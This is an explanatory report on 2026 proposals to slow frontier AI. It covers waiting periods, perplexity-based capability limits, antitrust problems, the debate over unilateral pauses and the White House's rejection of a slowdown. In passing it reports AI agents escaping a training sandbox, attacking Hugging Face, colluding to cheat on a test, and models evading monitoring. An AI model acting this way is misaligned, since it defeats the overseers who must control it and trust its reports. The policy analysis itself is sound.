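Häggström became more critical after the November essay, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic, as part of its own slowdown, would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Häggström wrote that he should have put the slower speed in his driving analogy at 85 km/h. If the edge were a year away, that would give the driver about three more weeks.

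## Waiting periods and capability limits: how a slowdown would be measured

Häggström's 85 km/h refers to the waiting period in Amodei's plan, one of the few parts with a number attached. A company would have to wait that long before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI may become until developers have adequate safeguards. Enforcing a waiting period requires checking how a company's staff use the model, while enforcing a capability limit requires measuring how capable a model is. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how far a single number can measure capability.

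### Amodei's waiting period

The waiting period is part of an outline for federal legislation in Amodei's November essay, which is based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that no company reaches full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

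A law against recursive self-improvement would have to define it, which is difficult because companies already do some of it every day. For years they have used AI models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

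He would regulate when a company may use a new model for this work, so lawmakers would not need a list of forbidden tasks. A company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

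Häggström calculated how much time Anthropic's trial would gain if Claude were six generations away from a model that the company could no longer stop. The table extends his calculation to the proposed law.

| | Wait per model | Delay over six generations | Delay if the older model is half as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's trial** | 14 days | 84 days | 42 days |
| **Proposed law, shorter wait** | 60 days | 360 days | 180 days |
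| **Proposed law, longer wait** | 90 days | 540 days | 270 days |

The totals in the middle column hold if each wait delays the next generation by its full length. Häggström grants this for the sake of argument, supposing that the company makes no progress while it waits and builds up nothing that would let it catch up afterwards. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model. If it were half as useful to them as the new one, each wait would delay them by only half its length, as the last column shows. Häggström also thinks six generations may be far too many. With three, every total would halve.

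A fixed wait has an advantage that his calculation leaves out: it slows development more as research gets faster. If a company takes 180 days to build each generation, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 270 days and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle 120 days and cuts the pace by three quarters. A company that needed each model to build the next could complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. The proposed law could therefore restrain a runaway process, but Anthropic's trial would do little to stop one.

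Companies could get around either version. They might improve their models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly greater" in capability than the last, or describe capability research as something else. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can also make it more capable. An embedded evaluator could spot such cases, but an agency would still have to rule on them.

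Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic could adopt the longer wait now. He writes that Amodei will not do so without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally.

Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and "a first small step". He won't go much further alone because he thinks that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The table also shows what Anthropic could lose, since each day it delays its models puts it a day further behind a company that does not wait. Anthropic might recover from an 84-day delay, but it would probably lose its place at the front after a delay of a year or more. Häggström's principle is persuasive if Anthropic's own models are the main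 danger, since waiting then postpones the disaster, but less so if a careless rival would build something just as dangerous on the original schedule.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI had been calling for shared rules on speed since early September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), said that developers needed shared standards for when to slow down or stop. He promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and he also wanted mandatory federal rules.

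In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The lowest limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

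This resembles Anthropic's original safety policy, under which the company would have stopped at a dangerous threshold until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that promise because it could not keep it alone. A limit binding every leading company would remove that excuse. OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting shared rules. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and it says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

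| | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's capability limits |
|---|---|---|
| **What it restricts** | Use of a new model to improve later ones | How capable models may become |
| **When the restriction ends** | After a set number of days | When developers show adequate safeguards |
| **What someone must check** | What staff use the model for | The model's capability and its safeguards |
| **Who would enforce it** | An agency, under the proposed law | Not specified |

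Unless the agency extends it, a waiting period ends on schedule even if nobody yet understands the new model. A capability limit doesn't have that weakness, but it could last for years, so a company would have a strong motive to dispute that it had reached one. OpenAI's version is also much less complete, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

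### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The idea came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, perplexity tracks the source of a model's abilities.

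A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. To calculate perplexity, testers take a real text and look up the probability that the model gave to each word that did come next. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four words in a text. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.83 equally likely words. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

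AI companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. In the example it is about 1.04. Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words. Testers score a model after pretraining, before the company trains it further.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has tested its models on internal code kept out of their training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main results. The last column below converts each score into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

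| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% |
| **Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics** | 0.76 | 47% |
| **Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities** | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

OpenAI's score rose only from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that could resolve open mathematical problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to set a limit in advance. Altman and Brockman also want limits relative to people, but the score doesn't measure how a model compares with a person.

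Recent figures suggest that any agreement would have to come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's log-perplexity scores for 13 models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years or more at the older rate.

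Part of that acceleration could come from the test itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its test data is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the trend. Another worry is that recent models may do well on code because companies have trained them more heavily on it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested this on models whose weights are public and found that their scores on code, web pages and other text moved closely together. That makes the worry less serious, although he could not run the test on OpenAI's own models.

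Perplexity has a clear advantage over limits on training compute. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity a much better guide than compute because much of companies' progress now comes from using compute more efficiently. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that this surprised many people in the field. A regulator who watched only compute could miss such improvements, but they would show up in perplexity if they came from better pretraining.

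### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's scores. He called OpenAI's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also called loss "an excellent research tool", because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale.

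The companies' scores are not directly comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), outsiders can compare only how steeply the two curves fall. To apply a common limit, all the companies would have to use the same test and keep its text out of their training data.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a company rewards a model for high-scoring answers. In this stage, models learn to solve science problems, write code and work as assistants. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, to show how much loss leaves out.

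| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had noted from OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining.

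Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress outside pretraining was about 52% as fast as total progress, so the limit could at most halve the pace.

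Halving the pace would still be a large slowdown, but Ivanov doubts that his estimate applies to the leading companies' private models. Under a cap, those companies would also put more money and people into whatever the cap did not cover, so progress there would probably speed up.

Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test, which can move the score without changing what the model can do. A company close to the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Smaller distortions would be harder to notice. If the model in the four-word example gave one of its words a probability of 0.05 instead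 of 0.25, its perplexity would rise from 2.83 to about 4.23.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained to get high scores may learn to exploit the scoring, as the agents at OpenAI tried to do when they attacked Hugging Face. Kaplan has good evidence that the measure misses reinforcement learning, but his prediction about how companies would respond is harder to test because no company has worked under such a limit. Anthropic also points out that labs could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

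Kaplan would combine several measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that he also wants evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's November essays mentions outside checks. His measures are closer to what people fear but harder to score. By August, Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best tests of automated research, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability from its testers.

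The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as based on "loss and other measurements", so Pachocki was not relying on loss alone. Kaplan has shown that a limit on loss would fail by itself. But loss could still serve as an early warning, because a company knows it before reinforcement learning begins and could prepare safeguards before making the model much more capable.

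### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Even if the companies settled on a measure, they might break the law by agreeing to limit themselves. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company normally has to decide for itself what to sell and when. If rivals jointly hold back better products, customers lose out, much as they do when rivals fix prices.

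Four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI on these grounds on 18 September, six days after Amodei published his first essay. They want to represent paying users across the United States, and they argue that a slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence of a deal, they cite the public replies in which Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. They also cite the July statement in which employees complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

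The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, as OpenAI did in September, and that companies may lobby for regulation or ask for an antitrust exemption. They object to companies agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through private, self-serving agreements.

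The case as filed is weakest on the alleged agreement. Courts generally want evidence that competitors made a deal, and public approval of an idea is not a promise to act on it. Musk endorsed Amodei's warning without committing his company to anything, and Anthropic committed only to outside evaluators. OpenAI's November proposal carries more legal risk because companies that adopted it would be agreeing on how capable their products could be. Kaplan describes it as something labs could adopt individually, which might reduce that risk, but they would still be adopting the same limits.

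Amodei had anticipated the problem. In September he asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. Officials would not have to take part, only "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman still saw no need to wait for an exemption.

That answer works for safeguards OpenAI builds alone, and probably for safety methods it publishes for others to copy. It is less convincing for the limits he proposed in November, which are meant to bind competitors too. Even Amodei's narrow waiver might not protect an agreement to delay a product, because it would cover conversations.

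Congress looked unlikely to grant a broad antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would let "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" collaborate free of antitrust law. He feared they would collude and stifle competition.

Without an exemption, regulators could still issue guidance on which discussions between companies they consider acceptable. They might treat sharing methods for monitoring models differently from agreeing on release dates. But guidance would not stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. Amodei's waiting period would avoid most of this difficulty if Congress enacted it, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

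## Should one company stop alone? The dispute of November 2026

Amodei will not go much beyond a 14-day wait while his rivals carry on. Häggström thinks he should. People who fear AI equally disagree about who is right. On 31 October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander took Amodei's side on the general question of whether one company should stop alone, in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and the abbreviation is Alexander's. Critics and supporters were still responding to the post in December.

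The dispute was about a unilateral pause, though nearly everyone in it would prefer a pause that everybody joined. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue by Alexander, makes fun of how often people confuse the two. In it, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause.

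### Plan A, Plan C and the three demands

Alexander simplifies a longer list of strategies from the AI Futures Project into two. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, find ways to raise human intelligence, or strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

Plan C is for a world that fails to get a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the careless ones. Shortly before their models become superintelligent, they agree to pause together and use their lead for alignment research. They release their AI just before a careless rival catches up, and hope that it is aligned. With a joint lead of six months, they can pause for at most six months. They stop late, as in the "surgical pause" that Alexander described in 2023, so that researchers can study the most advanced models.

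The plans need different preparations. Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies with a long lead, good alignment teams and the will to stop when the time comes. Alexander thinks people should work as hard as they can for Plan A while keeping Plan C ready. He attributes three demands to his opponents that he thinks would ruin it:

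- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander complains that these demands come with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. The most careful company would give up its lead, and whoever replaced it would probably care less about safety. He thinks people are giving up their chances under Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the chances of Plan A.

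Alexander also says that until about 2023, people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. In his account, a pause began to look achievable after ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI. He welcomes that change but thinks it has gone too far, since newcomers now suspect Plan C is a trick to speed up AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), denies that people in AI safety agree on pursuing Plan A alone.

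### When stopping alone improves the odds

A simple formula shows what the trade-off depends on. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause and *q* the chance that people survive without one. If survival under a pause is certain, then:

chance of survival = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose *p* is 0.2, and a campaign for unilateral stops raises it to 0.25 but also reduces *q* by a fifth, because careful companies lose ground. The table shows the result for a person who gives Plan C a 50% chance of working and for one who gives it 10%.

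| | Before the campaign | After the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***q* falls from 0.5 to 0.4** | 60% | 55% | 5 points worse |
| ***q* falls from 0.1 to 0.08** | 28% | 31% | 3 points better |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is general. The campaign does the same good and the same proportional harm in both rows, yet it is a mistake in one and worthwhile in the other. Someone who gives Plan C an even chance can accept a fall in *q* only to about 0.47 before the campaign does more harm than good. Someone who gives it a 10% chance can accept a fall to 0.04, a loss of more than half.

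The answer therefore depends on how hopeless Plan C is. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's hope therefore lies in doing well without one. Worlds without a pause contribute 40 of the original 60 points in the table's first row, but only eight of the 28 in the second.

There are good reasons to doubt that *q* is close to 0.5. Under Plan C, the careful companies must be ahead, recognise the last safe moment, stop then, and finish the alignment work within months. Anthropic has already dropped its written promise to pause, some of its best tests are no longer adequate for its models, and antitrust law may forbid rivals to pause together. Eli Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he has little reason to expect much from a six-month lead. Mowshowitz respects the view that alignment is almost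 hopeless under Plan C, but thinks it could also turn out to be difficult but quite achievable.

The formula also assumes that unilateral stops help Plan A and hurt Plan C, and people dispute both assumptions. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes that SURA hurts even the chance of a global pause, which would leave no argument for it. Mowshowitz calls the direction of the effect on Plan C unclear. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could hurt Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, for example because public alarm might make it harder for a leading company to skip the pause it depends on. If reasonable versions do help, there is no trade-off between the plans to calculate.

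### A stop that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this deep into his post. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a better one. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It keeps the staff and moves them to alignment and to products based on existing models. If no other company pauses in response, it starts training again.

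This would do much less damage to Plan C than a permanent stop. A company with a six-month lead that stopped completely for three months and persuaded nobody would still be about three months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up a month behind. The company would also spend those months studying today's models, whereas Alexander wants researchers to have the time later, when models are on the brink of superintelligence. Whether that is a waste depends on how much researchers can still learn from today's models.

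The effect of a halt depends on which work stops as well as how long it lasts. Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. Using his group's model, Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. A halt confined to large training runs may therefore be easy for the company mainly because it does little to slow progress. Irving's wider version, which also stops the smaller experiments, would slow progress more and be a more convincing sacrifice.

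A conditional stop should work best on rivals that would like to slow down but fear being left behind, as many of the employees who signed the July statement seem to. It gives those rivals evidence that someone else will stop too. It puts no pressure on a rival that only wants to win, since that rival can keep training for three months and close the gap.

Alexander would prefer a company to ask for a mutual pause before giving anything up. It could promise, for instance, to stop as soon as its main rivals did, which looks easier than stopping first. Irving disputes this because the company would later have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals' behaviour counts as a pause, while also considering how they will respond. He argues that companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A company that stops alone, in his view, can define the pause to suit its own teams and tighten the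 definition later with others.

OpenAI's halt in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, illustrates why Irving is right that a conditional promise to pause is hard to keep. A competitor that had promised to match any pause would have had to decide whether a response to an accident counted, and whether to stop all its training or only the equivalent part. Irving's own proposal has a similar problem, because the company that stops must judge whether its rivals have done enough for it to stay stopped.

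A country could also stop conditionally, as Lifland wants the United States to do while it negotiates with China. If the talks failed, he would look for other ways to slow China down, so that the United States could go slowly without losing. In early December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei, by contrast, would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. That is Plan A, and it leaves open what to do while no such freeze exists.

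### Whether careless companies would catch up

Nicholas Decker, who writes an economics blog, agrees with Alexander but is less worried about the danger. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that safety is expensive because a company has to pay for monitoring during training and accept delays when something looks risky. A company can afford this only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks in the closer race. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent of the company.

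He also thinks a pause would come too early, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. He argues that an AI that wiped people out would not survive, since there aren't enough robots to keep its machines running. He doesn't expect a sudden leap in ability either, because each new model has needed far more computing power than the last. A hostile AI would also have to hide its plans for a long time from other AIs set to watch it. He expects people will one day find a pause over today's models as silly as OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a far weaker model, for fear of misuse.

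Two of these reasons look weaker after the events of 2026. Most of that year's Claude models took surprisingly little computing power to train, so a large gain in ability doesn't always require a large increase in computing power. The OpenAI agents that worked together to cheat on a test are a poor sign for a plan that relies on AIs to report each other. The point about robots is stronger, but it concerns an AI that wants to survive. It is less reassuring about an AI that causes a catastrophe by mistake, or about people who use AI to make a biological weapon, which Decker counts among the realistic threats.

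His argument about catching up doesn't depend on those forecasts, and is strong when several companies are close together. If Anthropic alone had stopped in November, OpenAI would have had almost no catching up to do, because its best model was already roughly level with Anthropic's. The argument is weaker over a longer period, because followers learn from leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slowdown across the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train their own on (distillation), and less advanced algorithms and models to steal.

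The same reasoning is also an argument against Plan C. A careful company that rushes ahead to build a lead gives its pursuers something better to copy, so it loses part of that lead and everybody reaches the dangerous stage sooner. Mowshowitz similarly objects that advancing the frontier uses up time that the whole world needs. However, if one company stopped alone while another leader carried on, rivals would lose much less material to copy than they would in a national slowdown.

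### Whether safety-minded employees should resign

The demand that employees resign affects Plan C most directly when those employees work on alignment. A leading company that loses its best alignment researchers keeps its lead but can do less with it. Alexander therefore objects to telling people to resign without considering what their job is or how their employer compares with the others.

Mowshowitz thinks people who quit a major lab while raising the alarm obviously achieve something. The best recent evidence for this view is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Coxon's post about it drew a huge audience, and Amodei published his plan for a slowdown four days later. Amodei gave other reasons for the plan and may already have been preparing the essay, so nobody can say how much Coxon contributed. But few employees could have reached so many people while still working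 at a company.

Coxon had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. When someone in that job leaves, Plan C loses little alignment work, although the company may lose some of its lead. The balance is closer for alignment researchers, and the choices two of them made that autumn don't fit a simple rule that safety-minded people should leave or stay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, where he could keep examining the companies from outside. Paul Christiano, despite his pessimism, joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

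The effects of resigning also change as more people leave. Resignations probably become less newsworthy after the first prominent one, while each departure from a small alignment team may be harder to make up for than the last. People who stay can also speak publicly. The July statement carried weight because so many employees of the frontier companies had signed it.

Amodei's Race to the Top gives employees another reason to stay in the industry. It relies on companies competing for recruits who care about safety, and that pressure would disappear if all such people refused to work for them. Mowshowitz doubts that this pressure is worth much, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

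Decker fears that if employees are told no decent person may work at an AI lab, the labs will treat every warning as a ploy by people who want them gone. He compares this to climate change, where he thinks some people denied the problem because they feared the solutions. The risk is real, but the companies' own staff have issued many of the recent warnings, and those are harder to dismiss as hostile.

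Some people in AI safety also worry about the "raise awareness" half of SURA, fearing that an alarmed public could push politicians in unpredictable directions. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that they treat the public like a "wild and crazy god". She does not think that involving the public is very dangerous.

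### The moral argument about joining the race

Mowshowitz considers more than the odds. He writes that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing is to stop, and you need a very good reason not to. He thinks building such a thing is wrong under deontology, the kind of ethics that forbids some acts even when they would lead to a better result. He isn't a deontologist, but he takes the objection seriously.

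A deontologist could accept every number in the survival formula and still refuse to take part, much as a doctor may refuse to kill one patient to save two. A rule against taking part needs some limit on when it applies, since many ordinary technologies carry a tiny chance of disaster. But a 10% chance of human extinction, which many researchers consider realistic, would exceed almost any limit.

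In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on different moral grounds. He asks whether the world would be better if everyone acted on the plan's principle, and thinks it would not. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they should therefore get it first. He sees the same logic in openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, although Alexander's version is more thoughtful and reluctant.

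Buterin borrows a distinction from Alexander's own writing of the 2010s between logical argument, which favours whoever is right because true claims are easier to support, and violence, which is equally useful to both sides. He puts Plan C closer to violence, since any company can race and each can believe that it deserves to win. If five companies each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five will race. The industry has precedents for this. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and a group of OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company.

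Buterin traces the problem to a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco area, from seeking agreement in a large coalition to trusting a small one. He also sympathizes with Chinese and other companies that publish their models' weights, so he doesn't accept that they are simply the careless side. His objection is strongest as a warning about self-deception. A company's belief that it is safer than its rivals is weak evidence, because its rivals believe the same about themselves. But his test doesn't settle what a company should do when others have already refused to follow the better principle.

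That was the core of Alexander's reply, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces in part. Alexander repeated that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second a mutual pause among careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to carry it out. But he denied that people who had tried and failed to reach a bargain should then press the better side to surrender. He wrote that supporters of Ukraine can hate war without asking good soldiers to desert its army, and that a country can want a disarmament treaty without giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

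Ben Pace thought these comparisons left out what was wrong with joining the race. In one of his own, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly better at safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or resign and condemn both companies.

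The two sets of analogies differ on whether victory by the better side is safe. A Ukrainian victory does not threaten Ukrainians, and a nuclear weapon normally does harm only if somebody fires it. A misaligned superintelligence could kill the people who built it and everyone else, however good their intentions. Pace's doomsday device is the better comparison if the careful companies would probably lose control too, while Alexander's Ukraine is closer if their care makes a large difference. The moral dispute therefore depends again on *q*, at least for people who judge by results.

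Pace's militia example also includes a government strong enough to arrest both sides. The United States government has that power over American companies, so the example is a good argument for restraining Anthropic along with its competitors. It is less useful to a company deciding what to do while the government is not restraining any of them.

### Whether a pause could become permanent

A smaller group fears that a pause would prevent superintelligence from ever being built. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), a LessWrong user called wolajacy argues that never developing it would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction. The post reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to read "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

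The argument is partly economic. wolajacy thinks AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and investment depends on momentum. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Restarting would be hard, and progress would then depend only on gradual improvements in chips.

That last point suggests a long delay more than a permanent end. If the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million after six years and $31 million after ten. Investors would risk less and less money by starting again. Chips might improve more slowly without demand from AI companies, but they would have to stop improving almost entirely for the cost to remain an obstacle. Scaring off investors is also a much smaller worry when one company stops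 for three months than when the whole world stops for decades.

Grace had answered the general fear that a pause would never end on 10 November, before wolajacy's post. She thinks a pause is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares people with this worry to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In her view, people who refuse to pause for this reason trust themselves far more than their successors to make a sensible decision. She admits that the opposing view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

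Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI is aligned, since a model could always be scheming in secret, and so could the models that check it. A pause that lasted until alignment was solved would therefore never end, which is one reason successors might never restart. But he also compares alignment to language, which people use well enough without being able to prove that they understand each other. By the same reasoning, a government could end a pause when the evidence was good enough, without waiting for proof. The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as good enough, which the 2025 superintelligence statement also left open.

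The survival formula assumed that a pause always turns out well. A person who shares these fears can instead let *s* be the chance that it does, which makes the chance of a good outcome *ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*. For the person who gives Plan C 10%, the campaign for unilateral stops still improves the odds as long as *s* is above 0.4, so only a very strong fear of a permanent pause would change that person's mind. For the person who gives Plan C an even chance, the campaign was already a mistake, and any doubt about the pause makes it a worse one.

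## The White House accord and the case against slowing down

Most people in the dispute over whether to stop alone would welcome a slowdown that everybody joined, but President Trump's administration would not. It thinks the United States is in a race with China that it has to win, and that companies should look after the safety of their own models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls that does not limit the speed of AI development.

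### Trump's answer to the companies

Amodei published his plan for a slowdown on 12 September. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, and he told them that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*), but he accepted that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*).

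A day later he seemed to withdraw even that. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces a post in which Trump wrote that AI needs no control except a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and called the warnings "a hoax".

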